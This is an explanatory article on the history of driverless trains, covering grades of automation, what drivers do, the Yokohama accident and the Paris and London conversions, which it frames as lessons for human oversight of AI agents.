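# Driverless trains and human oversight of AI agents: what rail history shows

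## Grades of train automation and what a driver does

Train automation transfers a train crew's work to machines. Metro automation began in 1981. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), by the international association of public transport (UITP), reports that 60 cities had at least one metro line running with no staff on the trains by the end of 2023. UITP put the total length of those lines at 2,279 km, about 11% of the world's metro length and 75% more than in 2020.

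Driverless trains remain rare on main-line railways, the national networks that carry intercity, regional and freight trains. One mining railway in Western Australia runs long ore trains with nobody aboard, but almost everywhere else a driver sits in the cab. Much of the explanation is that a large part of a driver's job has nothing to do with making the train move. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, asked British railway staff whether trains should be easier to automate than cars, since they follow a fixed path to a timetable and the signalling system already knows where other trains are. Most of the staff rejected the idea.

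Organisations that use AI agents now face the same question of whether to remove the person in charge. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving a robot's arm. Organisations commonly keep some human oversight of agents, in which a person approves certain actions beforehand, watches the work, interrupts it or reviews the result, and has the power to change it. That person costs money and slows the agent down, so organisations have a steady incentive to remove them, but there is little agreement on when that is safe. *ARC* (2026), a proposed compliance scheme for autonomous robots, offers no route to approval for its highest level of autonomy, operation with no supervision and no set limits, because the available evidence does not support it. Railways have faced the decision for over forty years. They removed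 the person in some places, tried and failed in others, and elsewhere never tried.

### One train, from departure to the next stop

Three systems work together to move an automated train. Route-setting gives the train a path. A signaller, or a traffic management computer doing the signaller's routine work, requests a route, and the interlocking, the logic that ties points and signals together, blocks any unsafe combination. Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes the train if it goes too fast or runs beyond the track it has clearance to use. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within the limits that ATP enforces. The standard ATP on European main lines is the European Train Control System (ETCS). The rules for running ATO on top of ETCS come from EUG, a users' group of European railways.

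EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Scenarios* (2023) describes how a train with ETCS, ATO and a driver runs from one station to the next. While the train stands at the platform, the onboard ATO equipment tests itself and requests a Journey Profile and Segment Profiles by radio. The Journey Profile lists where the train must stop or pass and when, and the Segment Profiles describe the track. The interlocking locks the route, and ETCS gives the train a movement authority, which is permission to run up to a specific location. Once the doors are shut, the driver presses a flashing yellow button and ATO takes over the controls. It calculates the most energy-efficient speed curve that keeps to the timetable and stays within the ETCS limits, then powers, coasts and brakes to follow that curve. If the train cannot keep to its times, ATO sends a new estimate to the trackside equipment, which can return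 a revised profile. ATO stops the train at the right spot in the next station, and either the driver or the system opens the doors.

During a run like this, ETCS continuously compares speed and position with their limits but does nothing visible. It would brake if ATO exceeded those limits, so an ATO command for too much speed should only make the train late. For this reason, EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) can class ATO as not safety-critical. ETCS and other protection systems handle the safety functions, and ATO may drive only where ETCS is protecting the train.

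That arrangement depends on continuous protection, which not every line has. Britain's TPWS, an older and simpler system, acts only at certain places, mostly the signals, speed restrictions and buffer stops where the risk is highest, according to guidance from the Office of Rail and Road, the British rail regulator. Elsewhere on such a line, safety depends on the driver's attention.

### The grades of automation

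The railway industry grades automation by who does which job. The international standard IEC 62290, whose first part has a new edition, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), defines a grade of automation (GoA) as the level that results from "sharing responsibility for given basic functions of train operation" between staff and system. The table below condenses a task list from a related standard, IEC 62267, which the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reprints in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024).

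| Task | GoA0: on sight | GoA1: non-automated | GoA2: semi-automated | GoA3: driverless | GoA4: unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Keeping to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Accelerating and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Watching the track for obstacles and people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
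| Doors and safe departure | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting the train into service, supervising its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Fire, derailment, evacuation | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff, or both |

The table follows EUG in assigning acceleration and braking at GoA2 to ATO, because automatic driving is the only difference between GoA1 and GoA2. This is the one cell that differs from the regulator's reprint, which assigns both tasks to staff.

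The largest step is from GoA2 to GoA3, where nobody has to watch the line ahead any more. A GoA3 train still carries an attendant, who has some duties at the doors and in emergencies but need not sit at the front. (Japan has added a GoA2.5 in between, with an attendant in the front cab who holds no driving licence.) "Driverless" therefore covers both GoA3 and GoA4, while "unattended" means only GoA4. On a main line, a GoA4 train may still have staff aboard, because a footnote in EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023) defines "no staff on-board" as no staff competent to operate the train. A catering steward, for example, would not change the grade.

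For emergencies at GoA4, the bottom right cell, the standard allows for people in the operations control centre, and in practice an unattended line relies on them heavily. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale but assigns these emergencies to the system alone.

A grade describes how a train is being operated at a given time on a given stretch of line. It does not measure how safe the train is or how capable its equipment is, and IEC leaves safety levels to a separate risk analysis of each application. The grade can change during a journey. If a staff member starts driving a GoA4 train, EUG counts it from that moment as GoA2, or as GoA1 if only manual driving is available.

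The IEC defined the grades for urban transport on track that is "segregated from general road and pedestrian traffic". The EU Agency for Railways (ERA) has a main-line version in its glossary entry *Grade of Automation*, which keeps the wording but drops the reference to urban guided transport, even though main-line track is not segregated in the same way. Some engineers would prefer a different scale. According to *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), a paper from the York group behind the staff interviews, Tang Tao of Beijing Jiaotong University has proposed one based on how much responsibility the vehicle bears.

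Europe's main-line specification for GoA2 took legal effect in 2023. For higher grades, Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, has built prototypes and run a pilot train on a line in the Czech Republic. The design adds two components that GoA2 does not need, one to replace the driver's perception and one to replace the driver's behaviour when something goes wrong.

### What a driver does besides driving

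At GoA3 and GoA4, a machine or an attendant must take over every driver function, but EUG recorded in December 2023 that the full list of those functions was still an open point. The description below draws on regulators, engineers building systems to replace drivers, and drivers.

A driver's most obvious task is looking out of the window. Signalling keeps trains apart by detecting them, but it generally does not detect a fallen tree or a person on the track. R2DATO, a European research project on automated trains, asked eight companies and research bodies which situations an autonomous train would have to perceive. After the project set priorities, its *D5.2* (2025) listed 59 use cases for unplanned obstacles and events on or near the line.

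Drivers also notice things that no rule book lists as a separate duty. A driver usually hears or feels it when the train strikes something, so a train without a driver needs equipment to detect this. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026), from the Digital Rail Germany programme, therefore sets out initial requirements for a system that detects impacts and objects under the wheels, with a feasibility study to refine them. The Office of Rail and Road adds track defects, failing infrastructure and severe weather, which railways learn about partly from what drivers see. It also mentions how passengers behave when no staff are present.

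Drivers also need to know the route. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* calculates that a British signal, which should be visible for four to eight seconds before the train passes it, must be visible from 220 to 440 metres away at 125 mph. A train at that speed needs much further than that to stop, so its driver has to know what is coming before it comes into view. Drivers' representatives interviewed by Hunter and colleagues said that drivers learn to anticipate the positions of signals and level crossings and the entry speed of each station kilometres ahead. This takes weeks or sometimes months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. There were only eight interviewees, recruited through the train drivers' union ASLEF, so their coolness towards removing drivers is no surprise, but their account of the work is hard to replace. They were also enthusiastic about technology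 that helps a driver read signs and signals.

If ATO fails its self-test, the driver can still drive by hand, and if the whole train fails, the driver is there to find out why and perhaps get it moving. For an unattended train, the Office of Rail and Road allows three substitutes: a qualified person boards and drives from a console at restricted speed, a control-room operator drives it remotely with a clear view of the track, or another train retrieves it. The railway operator must also have an evacuation plan, with timings, that works anywhere on the system and is at least as effective as having staff on board. Every carriage must have a two-way voice link to a controller.

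Finally, the driver is responsible for the train. Under EUG's procedure, a driver who switches ATO off assumes that responsibility and continues by hand. This operating rule does not settle liability in court, but it identifies a person whose decisions an employer, an investigator or a judge can examine afterwards. British drivers also have authority to match their responsibility, as Hunter and colleagues report that their handbook lets them override a signaller or guard if they have good enough reason.

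On an unattended line, this responsibility moves to the control room. After obstacle detection has stopped a train, the Office of Rail and Road wants an authorised, competent person to record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue before releasing the train. The regulator asks for the same record when a door obstruction will not clear or a passenger has forced a door. Its overall test for replacing a human function is that safety should be at least as good as it was when people did the job.

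### Separated lines, open lines and exceptions

How much of this work a railway must replace depends on what can get onto the track. On a separated line, tunnels, viaducts, fences or platform-edge barriers physically keep out people, road vehicles and other traffic. An open line has level crossings, unfenced track or mixed traffic, so obstacles can appear on it. Most automated metros are separated and most main lines are open, but there are partial exceptions. A main line may run for long distances behind good fences, and people can get onto the track at every station of a metro that has no platform barriers.

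Physically separating trains from people and obstacles reduces how much a driver, or the sensors replacing one, must watch. When a train leaves a platform without barriers, British rules require sensors to check the whole gap between platform and train as well as the track ahead. If there are barriers, the sensors must check only the space between barrier and train, along with the track ahead. Out on the line, the rules require obstacle detection only where it is needed for safety and so far as it is reasonably practicable, a condition that would apply very differently to a sealed tunnel and a rural line with farm crossings.

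Even a fully fenced railway has exceptions, which are events the automatic system cannot resolve in normal operation, such as an obstacle, a breakdown or a trapped passenger. Many of these put the railway into degraded mode, in which it keeps running under special rules, usually slower and with more people involved. At GoA2 the handover to the driver is short. If ATO fails while the train is moving, the equipment alerts the driver and, after a set reaction time, applies the brakes until the driver acknowledges the alert and takes over. At GoA4 there is no driver, so controllers diagnose the problem remotely, and staff sometimes have to travel to the train. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, the Office of Rail and Road requires a train without passengers to cover the entire line before normal service resumes. If that train is also running unattended, it must go slowly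 enough to stop before hitting anything in its path.

### When standing still is safe

Train automation relies on trains having a safe state, a condition that a system can enter at any moment and that stops harm from growing. For most trains, that means standing still. A stationary train has no momentum left to do damage, and the signalling keeps other trains away from it. Athar and colleagues describe fail-safe design as one in which a fault moves the railway to a conservative condition, such as a stopped train or a signal at danger. The automation can therefore stop the train without diagnosing the fault and leave the diagnosis to a person. An aircraft in flight does not have this option.

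A train can wait safely only for so long, and only in the right place. A train on fire in a tunnel gets more dangerous by the minute. Railway standards reflect this. The IEC uses the term "safe place" for somewhere, such as a station, where passengers can get out with little risk, and has another term for stretches that a train may enter only if it can clear them completely. Under the British rules, a passenger alarm holds the train if it is at a platform. Between stations, the alarm alerts controllers, who direct the train to stop at the next suitable point, where emergency crews can reach it.

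Passengers can make a safe stop unsafe by leaving the train. A presentation by STRMTG, the French state's technical service for the safety of guided transport, describes the usual sequence. A metro train stands in a tunnel for more than ten or fifteen minutes, or less if it is crowded or hot, and somebody who panics or is about to faint pulls the handle that unlocks the doors. Passengers are then on foot in the tunnel, perhaps beside a live rail, with trains on the next track. This happens often enough on unattended lines that UITP has published a collection of its members' experience with "spontaneous evacuations", which take place without any staff to help. The Office of Rail and Road says a forced door must bring the train to an emergency stop, alert controllers so that they can halt other trains nearby, and cut the electricity.

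A stop that protects everyone on board can still do harm elsewhere. In 2023, attackers in Poland halted trains by transmitting the radio stop command, which had no authentication. Athar and colleagues cite the case to show how attackers can use a safety function to shut down a railway. One union safety officer interviewed by Hunter and colleagues said that people who cannot take the train will drive, which is more dangerous, and that the industry should discuss the risk of closing a line but does not.

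## The first metros built without drivers

The first driverless trains, which ran long before 1981, carried mail. *A Review of the Development of Urban Railway Transport Full Automatic Operation* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2018) begins its history with a 10.5 km narrow-gauge line that carried letters between London sorting offices from 1927 to 2003. By January 1962, New York had an automated passenger train on the shuttle between Times Square and Grand Central. Its equipment started the train, regulated its speed, stopped it at the platform and worked the doors, so the train did not technically need a crew. An attendant still rode on board because the union intervened and passengers needed reassurance. In 1964 a fire damaged some of the cars and a platform, and the shuttle never ran automatically again.

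Nearly twenty years therefore passed between a passenger train that could run by itself and a city line designed to run that way. Kobe, Lille and Vancouver built new lines, which had no existing drivers to displace, and designers could plan the track, stations and staffing for trains with nobody in charge on board.

### Kobe, Lille and Vancouver

Kobe's Port Island line opened in February 1981, and Osaka opened a similar line the same year. Both were designed from the start to run without crew, according to *Realisation of unmanned operation of urban public transportation system*, from Japan's Institute of Electrical Engineers (IEEJ). Until then, driverless transport had existed only on confined sites such as airports. The Kobe trains have rubber tyres and follow guide rails at the side of their own guideway. Every station has full-height platform doors, according to Japan Trains Live, a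 rail information site. Control-centre staff took over much of what remained of the driver's job. They manage all the trains together, watch for faults and operate equipment remotely when something goes wrong. IEEJ reports that later lines in Japan and abroad kept this basic design.

Kobe's trains may not have run unattended from the start. According to Japan Trains Live, they carried attendants until fully unattended running began on 1 August 1982, which would make the first eighteen months GoA3.

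Lille opened its first line on 25 April 1983, using a French system called VAL. Each train had two cars, was 26 metres long and carried 152 people. Such short trains needed only short platforms, which kept construction cheap. They could also follow each other every 60 seconds. With drivers, the operator would have to pay one for each small train, so the design suits automation particularly well. Lille also put doors along its platforms to keep passengers off the track. Lu and colleagues say it was the first to do so, although Kobe's doors seem to be older.

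Vancouver's first line opened in 1985 or, according to Parkinson's *SkyTrain High Technology Rapid Transit in Vancouver* (1989), in 1986. It has steel wheels and runs mostly on viaducts, with a short tunnel in the city centre. The trains have magnetic brakes that grip the track for emergency stops. The signalling system exchanges data with each train through cable loops and keeps it a safe distance behind the moving train ahead, whereas older systems divide the track into fixed sections. The trains had no drivers, and Parkinson describes stations with no permanent staff, where passengers bought their own tickets. Roving employees gave information, checked tickets, provided security and supervised the system.

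On all three lines, separation removed most of the driver's lookout duty, and equipment took over driving and the doors. Staff still helped passengers and dealt with faults, either from a control room or by travelling to the problem. Kobe New Transit's station guide *Sannomiya*, for example, asks wheelchair users to tell a member of staff before they board, because the train is driverless.

The platform edge was the weakest point in the separation, and not every line had doors there. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* found platform doors at 77% of stations on unattended lines. The main alternative is a system that detects people or objects on the track, such as Lyon's infrared sensors.

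Automation also brought a new kind of maintenance. After twenty years, Kobe's control-room interfaces were outdated and spare parts were hard to keep in stock, so the operator had to replace two essential systems (Yamamoto and Nakazumi, 2012, *An Update of the ATS and AFC Systems for Kobe Portliner*).

### From small trains to large networks

Growth was slow at first. In 2000 only 13 cities had an unattended line, and UITP puts the combined length of these lines at 205 km. By the end of 2018 there were 64 lines in 42 cities, totalling 1,026 km, about 7% of the world's metros. The technology started on small vehicles, but by then three quarters of that length had medium- or high-capacity trains, which hold at least 300 passengers each.

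UITP expected the 2018 length to triple by 2023. It slightly more than doubled, reaching 2,279 km at the end of that year, or 11% of world metro length, according to UITP's current figures. Rollingstock World quotes a lower figure for 2023, 1,686 km or 9%, from a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger. That study probably used older data, because its figures imply a world total of about 18,700 km, which is close to UITP's total for 2021.

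The most recent estimate, over 2,300 km, comes from *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026) by RATP Dev, an operator in the group that runs the Paris metro. That looks too low. It includes 1,000 km for China, whereas Hou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Urban Rail Transit Operations in Chinese Mainland China in 2024*, count 1,486 km on the mainland at the end of 2024, of which 426 km opened that year. Riyadh then added 176 km, the world's longest driverless network according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)* (2025). Adding the 2024 Chinese openings and Riyadh's network to UITP's figure for 2023 gives almost 2,900 km, though the sources may not all define a metro in the same way.

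Nearly all of this is newly built line. Nuremberg and Paris had converted existing lines by 2012, and by 2018 seven European cities, including London, had confirmed further conversions. But UITP expected conversions to account for less than 7% of the growth over the following decade, which it attributed to the difficulty of installing full automation on a line that has to stay open.

### A train in trouble between stations

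German practice, as Lu and colleagues describe it, calls for unattended trains to have several heat and smoke detectors in the passenger area and in every equipment compartment under the floor. It also calls for live cameras and a voice link, so a controller can see into the carriage and talk to passengers. If a smoke detector goes off in a tunnel, under German regulations the train should continue to the next station rather than stop, because rescue is easier there. Staff or firefighters can meet it at the platform. Metro stations are on average 1,376 metres apart, according to UITP, so a train travelling at 40 km/h would cover that distance in about two minutes.

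A train that cannot move is a harder problem, and the automation often causes it. STRMTG's *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025) lists frequent "safety fallbacks", in which the automatic system stops trains in tunnels as a precaution. The controller has to find the fault from the data on the screen, tell passengers what is happening and try to restart the train remotely. If that fails, staff have to travel to the train or send another train to retrieve it. The last resort is to lead passengers out along the tunnel or viaduct, which is much easier if there is a walkway.

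A controller working remotely can also misjudge what is wrong. In 2021 an earthquake near Tokyo derailed a driverless train with rubber tyres. About ten minutes later a controller switched the power rails back on, intending to move the train to the nearest station. The current ran to earth, and sparks and smoke came from under the floor.

Controllers have to fix the fault before any passenger pulls the handle that unlocks the doors. Once a train has left the station area and stopped in the tunnel, STRMTG treats pulling the handle as the irreversible start of an evacuation, even if the controller was about to fix the fault. Service cannot resume until everybody is off the track, so one passenger can turn a short technical delay into a long closure.

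French networks have evacuated trains between stations an average of 40 times a year over the past decade, and the number is rising. Some of these evacuations involved several thousand people. STRMTG's examples include the RER A, a regional line whose trains have drivers, so we cannot tell from this count whether removing drivers makes evacuations more common. A stranded train can now hold far more people than in Lille, where a VAL train held at most 152. Trains on the Grand Paris Express and the RER hold between 500 and 2,000. Stations are also getting further apart. With no driver on the spot, the operator can only estimate how many people need help, what resources to send and how long it will take.

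STRMTG has responded with 19 sheets of good practice. Twelve deal with preventing the situations that lead to mass evacuations, and five cover managing an evacuation, including how quickly to decide on one and how to help passengers with reduced mobility. STRMTG also advises passengers to wait, leave the handle alone, reassure other people and, if there is real danger, press the call button.

### The Yokohama accident

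On all these lines, the system stops the train when something fails. But on 1 June 2019, a train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line failed and drove off in the wrong direction. The line had opened in 1989 with drivers, switched to automatic driving with a crew on board in 1992, and removed the crew in 1994. The account below comes from the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021).

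Two wires set the train's direction. The F cable was live for outbound runs, and the R cable was live for inbound runs. If both wires went dead, the motor controllers kept using the last direction they had received. A separate wire carried the command to apply power.

In the first car, a bundle of cables lay against the sharp edge of a stainless-steel part, where workers could not see the contact. Six years of vibration wore through the insulation of the F cable. About an hour before the accident, during an outbound run, the cable shorted against the steel and broke. The train kept going because its stored direction was outbound. At the far end of the line, the R cable went live as it should, and the train returned to the terminus at Shin-Sugita. When it was due to reverse again there, both cables were dead and the stored direction was inbound, so at 20:14:57 it started towards the end of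 the track.

Several checks should have prevented this. The station equipment verified the train's direction before departure, but it used the signal from a different pair of wires, which select the leading cab and were intact. The train also had a function that detected backward movement by comparing the wheels' rotation with the live direction wire, but it did nothing when neither wire was live. The protection against overrunning the terminus relied on an antenna at the front of the train, which was now the end furthest from the buffer. The antenna reached the protected zone 86 millimetres after the other end had hit the buffer.

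The train hit the buffer at about 25 km/h, although the buffer was designed for 10 km/h. The motors were still driving the train forward on impact, and the emergency brake came on only because the shock opened a door. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were injured, 12 of them seriously, which in Japanese accident reports means more than 30 days of medical treatment.

The response shows roughly how quickly people can reach an unattended train in good conditions. Two dispatchers in the control room were watching all the trains and stations. They learned that something had happened from an emergency-brake alert and a passenger's call, and at 20:17 they contacted the station to arrange an ambulance. Station staff boarded at 20:18. The ambulance crew arrived at 20:30, and all the injured were off the train by 20:56. Shin-Sugita was one of only three staffed stations on the line, so passengers on a train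 stranded elsewhere would probably have waited longer.

#### Why nobody had foreseen it

The line's older trains would not have moved, because their motor controllers did not store a direction. Ordinary Japanese trains generally have a different safeguard, which blocks the power command unless there is also a direction command. The new trains combined two parts that each had a good record, a circuit based on the older fleet and a motor controller from ordinary trains, but the combination had neither safeguard.

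The operator and the manufacturer held 32 design review meetings but did not consider what would happen if a direction wire broke. The operator thought the manufacturer was responsible for the design of the whole vehicle, but the manufacturer thought its suppliers were responsible for the design and safety of their own devices. Some suppliers had withheld details as trade secrets. Six other Japanese operators of unattended lines already compared several direction signals and held the train if the signals did not match.

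After the accident, the operator changed the software so that the motors work only when exactly one direction wire is live. The emergency brake now comes on if the wheels turn while both direction wires are dead, and the station equipment now receives the state of the wires themselves. The operator also put protective material around the cables in every train of the type. It carried out a systematic hazard analysis of the automatic system, which the Japan Transport Safety Board found to be uncommon for trains built for Japanese operators. The board recommended that the transport ministry have operators and manufacturers settle who is responsible for the system as a whole before design work begins.

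#### Could a driver have stopped it?

A driver who was paying attention would probably have stopped the train before it hit the buffer. The Japan Transport Safety Board says a crew would be expected to notice a train running backward and make an emergency stop. The train moved for about eight seconds and covered 24.5 metres before the collision. If its brakes slowed it at least as quickly as its motors had accelerated it, a driver would have had about five seconds to act. That is enough time for somebody who has just departed and feels the train move the wrong way, but a distracted driver might not have reacted in time.

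Even without a driver, any of the circuits used elsewhere would have held the train at the platform. But a driver would have noticed the wrong movement without anybody having to predict a broken wire. Engineers who remove the driver have to predict such failures or build a check that works whatever the cause. The second approach is more robust. The new braking rule, for example, stops a train that moves without a direction command, however the command was lost.

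### How good is the evidence on safety and reliability?

Much of the published evidence behind the good reputation of unattended metros comes from organisations that run or sell them. Their trade body, UITP, lists safety and availability among the benefits of automation identified by experts from a group of metro operators. Lu and colleagues conclude that long operation has fully proved automatic driving safe, but they give no accident rates. Most of them worked for an institute of CRRC, the Chinese train manufacturer, and one worked for a Shanghai metro company. RATP Dev bases its study on more than thirty interviews across the industry, and its estimate of 15–20% energy savings comes from a sales director at Siemens Mobility, which supplies automated metros.

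Vancouver's line carried 90 million people in its first three and a half years, "safely with high reliability" in Parkinson's words. The Yokohama line had run unattended for 25 years before its accident, and the investigators found no earlier case of an unattended train running in reverse. These records make it unlikely that unattended metros are especially dangerous, but they don't show that such lines are safer than similar ones with drivers. That comparison would require accident and delay rates for lines of comparable age, traffic and equipment.

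RATP Dev attributes the safety gains to continuous speed control and platform protection, and a line can have both while keeping its drivers. A new unattended line may easily outperform an old line with drivers, mainly because it has platform doors and modern signalling. The reliability argument depends more on removing the driver. An operator that does not need a driver for every train can add trains at short notice and does not have to cancel one because a driver is missing.

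## Paris and London: converting lines that already had drivers

Unlike Kobe, Lille and Vancouver, Paris and London already had drivers on their metro lines. Both metros are more than a century old, and their drivers belong to strong unions. Between 2011 and the end of 2012, RATP, which runs the Paris metro, removed the drivers from Line 1, its oldest and most crowded line. London has had trains that drive themselves between stations since the Victoria line opened in 1968, but every Underground train still carries a driver. As of 2026, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, has no plans to remove them.

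Politicians who want driverless trains in London tend to blame the unions. TfL points to the tunnels and the cost.

### How Paris converted Line 1

RATP already had one unattended line, Line 14, a new line that opened in 1998. In January 2003 it began to study whether it could convert an old line without closing it, which no metro had tried. Churchill (2012), who had run Line 14 and then directed the conversion, explains in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* why RATP chose Line 1. Almost everything that an automatic system would replace there was already at the end of its life. The signalling dated from 1956, the control centre from 1967 and the automatic train control from 1972. RATP had introduced the trains only in 1997, but it could move them to Line 4, which needed newer ones, and buy trains without cabs for Line 1 with very little waste.

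Line 1 also had problems with delays. It carried 750,000 passengers a day, and 72% of the delays came from people on the track or obstructed train doors. Platform doors would prevent many of these incidents, whether or not the trains had drivers.

RATP's board approved the project in April 2004, and the regional transport authority followed in December. Installing platform doors was one of the hardest parts. The platforms were a century old and could not bear the load, so contractors strengthened them at night and closed each station for a weekend while the concrete dried. After trying three types of door on Line 13, RATP chose doors 1.5 metres high, which were easier to fit than full-height ones. The first working station got its doors in March 2009, and the last was Bastille, where the platforms lie on tight curves, in April 2011. By the time automatic trains started, crews had carried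 out about 13,500 jobs on the line. RATP says only 0.7% of passengers had to change their journeys.

In the meantime, the old trains had to stop accurately enough to line up with the new doors. Rail Engineer, a British trade magazine that interviewed Churchill in early 2012, reports that RATP staff visited London's Jubilee line to see how trains with drivers did this.

#### "Better than the train driver in all fields"

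RATP's safety rule required the new system to be "better than the train driver in all fields" (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012, slides, *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line*). This is stricter than the British test of at least equal safety. To apply RATP's rule, the operator had to analyse every safety task drivers performed, including those nobody had thought of as separate tasks.

A straight carriage leaves a gap beside a curved platform, and a passenger could be trapped there after both the train doors and the platform doors had closed. On an ordinary line, the driver would check for this before leaving. On Line 1, RATP fitted a bar on the track side of the platform doors so that a trapped passenger could unlock them. At the widest gaps, at the ends of the Bastille platforms, it added laser sensors that detect a person and stop the train from leaving. It also fitted a step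 with rubber teeth below the platform edge to reduce the risk of falling through the gap.

Fourtune and colleagues count over 165 risks that the project solved, but they do not list them. They presented their slides in March 2012, when more than half the trains still had drivers, so the count shows how thorough the analysis was but not how well the line performed afterwards. An analysis of the driver's tasks also cannot cover a failure that nobody has foreseen, as at Yokohama.

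#### Running both kinds of train together

On 3 November 2011 RATP put the first eight automatic trains into passenger service, running between trains with drivers. This mixed running lasted about a year and created dangers that neither system has alone. Drivers had to walk across the sidings to reach their trains while other trains moved there with nobody on board. RATP divided the terminus areas into red zones, where staff could not walk, and green zones, where they could. Some staff also worried that an automatic train might set off by itself before engineers had finished its safety tests, which the project team called "mad train syndrome".

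Line 14 had six months of trial running before it opened. Line 1 was in daily use, and its trial running amounted to about one day of service. *Automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012), a presentation by the regional transport authority Île-de-France Mobilités, lists the faults that appeared once passengers were on board: some trains stopped communicating, the system lost track of where others were, and there was trouble with doors and with the bar that detects obstacles. Reliability improved about as fast as it had on Line 14, but each failure affected far more people than on Line 14, which had started with only 100,000 passengers a day.

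The authority also compared delays on the two systems while they ran side by side. Delays were frequent but short on trains with drivers, and rare but usually long on automatic trains. This would be expected if a driver can fix small problems on the spot and an unattended train has to wait for somebody to arrive. In response, RATP placed mobile teams every four or five stations, ready to reach a train in difficulty. It also kept the lineside signals so that staff could drive trains by hand in degraded mode.

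### The settlement with the drivers

Line 1 had about 250 drivers, according to Rail Engineer. RATP offered them three main options: move to another line, stay on Line 1 until the conversion was complete and then retire, or retrain for a more senior job in the control centre or the stations. The mobile recovery teams also provided some short-term work. RATP ran more than a dozen other metro lines, nearly all with drivers, so it could eliminate the driver's job on Line 1 without dismissing the drivers.

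Fourtune and colleagues say RATP would decide on the scheme only when it had solved the "social issues", and the dates partly support this. RATP began explaining its plans to staff and unions in 2002 and signed a first agreement on 12 July 2004, after its own board had approved the project but before the transport authority did. The agreement specifically on driving jobs came on 19 December 2007, after RATP had placed the main contracts and about three months after heavy work began. The unions had accepted the principle early, but the drivers' detailed terms were still open when the project was already expensive to stop, which probably gave both sides a reason to settle.

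These accounts come from RATP's managers or from a journalist who interviewed them, and managers of a successful project have reason to remember the talks as constructive. But RATP ran the old and new systems side by side for a year with help from drivers whose jobs on the line were about to disappear, and it could hardly have done that if they had opposed it. American rail unions, by contrast, have sought rules that set a minimum number of people on each train.

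#### Costs, gains and the next lines

The conversion cost €600 million, of which €400 million went on trains, €150 million on automation and telecommunications, and the rest on platform doors. RATP financed it and was to recover the money from operating gains by 2039. Its managers forecast that running costs per carriage-kilometre would fall by 30%, peak capacity would rise by about 10% and lost service would fall from 2.5% to under 0.5%. They also said they could change the timetable for an unexpected event at an hour's notice, whereas changes had previously taken three months. On 9 January 2012, when a fault closed part of the RER A, RATP sent out every available train and Line 1 carried a million people in a day.

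RATP expected to recover the investment in less than ten years, while TfL later reported a payback period of fifteen. Savings on drivers' wages could explain much of the payback. Excluding the trains, since Line 4 needed newer ones anyway, leaves €200 million. Spread over fifteen years and 250 drivers, that is about €53,000 per driver per year, a plausible cost of employing a driver. This rough calculation ignores interest, the recovery teams' wages and all other benefits.

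RATP then converted Line 4, and Line 13 is next. Siemens Mobility, which supplied the automation for Line 1, has a contract to convert Line 13 from GoA2 to GoA4 by late 2032, ten years after the transport authority decided on the conversion. The line, which carries more than 550,000 passengers a day, will get new trains from 2027. As on Line 1, RATP is replacing the trains, the automation and the control centre in one programme.

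### London's automatic trains with staff on board

London reached GoA2 before most cities, on the Victoria line, and several other Underground lines now run in the same way.

The Docklands Light Railway (DLR), in east London, went one step further, to GoA3. Its trains have no driver's cab, but an attendant rides on each one. It opened to passengers in August 1987, only five years after a first report on possible routes, according to the Greater London Authority's *Capital funding and delivery report* (2025). Supporters of driverless Tube trains often cite it. Bull replies in *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* that the DLR keeps its open platforms only because it has "grandfather rights", permission to continue under the rules of its time, and that the Office of Rail and Road would require platform doors if the line were built today.

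The DLR is also much less crowded than the Underground. *Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020), which summarises a leaked TfL business case, reports that the DLR's ten busiest pairs of stations had 28% of the demand of the Underground's ten busiest. As the DLR has filled up, attendants on its busiest parts have moved closer to a driver's job. At peak times, they now work from the control panel at the front of the train to manage the risk from crowding.

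#### From promise to funding condition

Driverless Tube trains first became a prominent question when Boris Johnson was Mayor of London. In 2010 he told members of the London Assembly that he would rather spend money on capacity than on "a new breed of driverless train". By 2012 he was campaigning for re-election on a promise of trains with "train captains" like the DLR's (Hoscik, 2012, *TfL: No driverless Tubes until after Boris has left City Hall*). In July 2020, as prime minister, he said "Let's not be the prisoners of the unions any more" and proposed making driverless trains a condition of government money for TfL, whose fare income had collapsed in the pandemic.

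TfL's business case of August 2020 reached ASLEF, the train drivers' union, in October. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* quotes its main figures. Converting the whole network to GoA4 would cost over £7 billion. Extra revenue and lower running costs would recover only about a fifth of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion. But driverless operation would offer "reasonable value for money" if TfL combined it with new trains and signalling on a line that needed them anyway.

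Two of TfL's arguments explain why the savings were so small. First, passengers would gain most from platform doors, level boarding and ordinary automatic driving, and TfL could install all of these and keep the driver. Second, TfL expected to need an attendant on every train in the deep tunnels, which would cancel most of the saving on staff.

The government went ahead with its conditions, but they were weaker than Johnson's words suggested:

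- In October 2020 the transport secretary, in Shapps (2020), *Transport for London Settlement Letter*, required TfL to work with an expert review of driverless trains. If TfL failed to meet this or other non-financial conditions, the government could withhold at most £25 million from a grant of £905 million.
- In June 2021, in a second letter, Shapps (2021) required "sufficient progress" towards converting at least one line to GoA3, "subject to a viable business case". TfL and the government were to prepare full business cases for the Waterloo & City line within 12 months and the Piccadilly line within 18.
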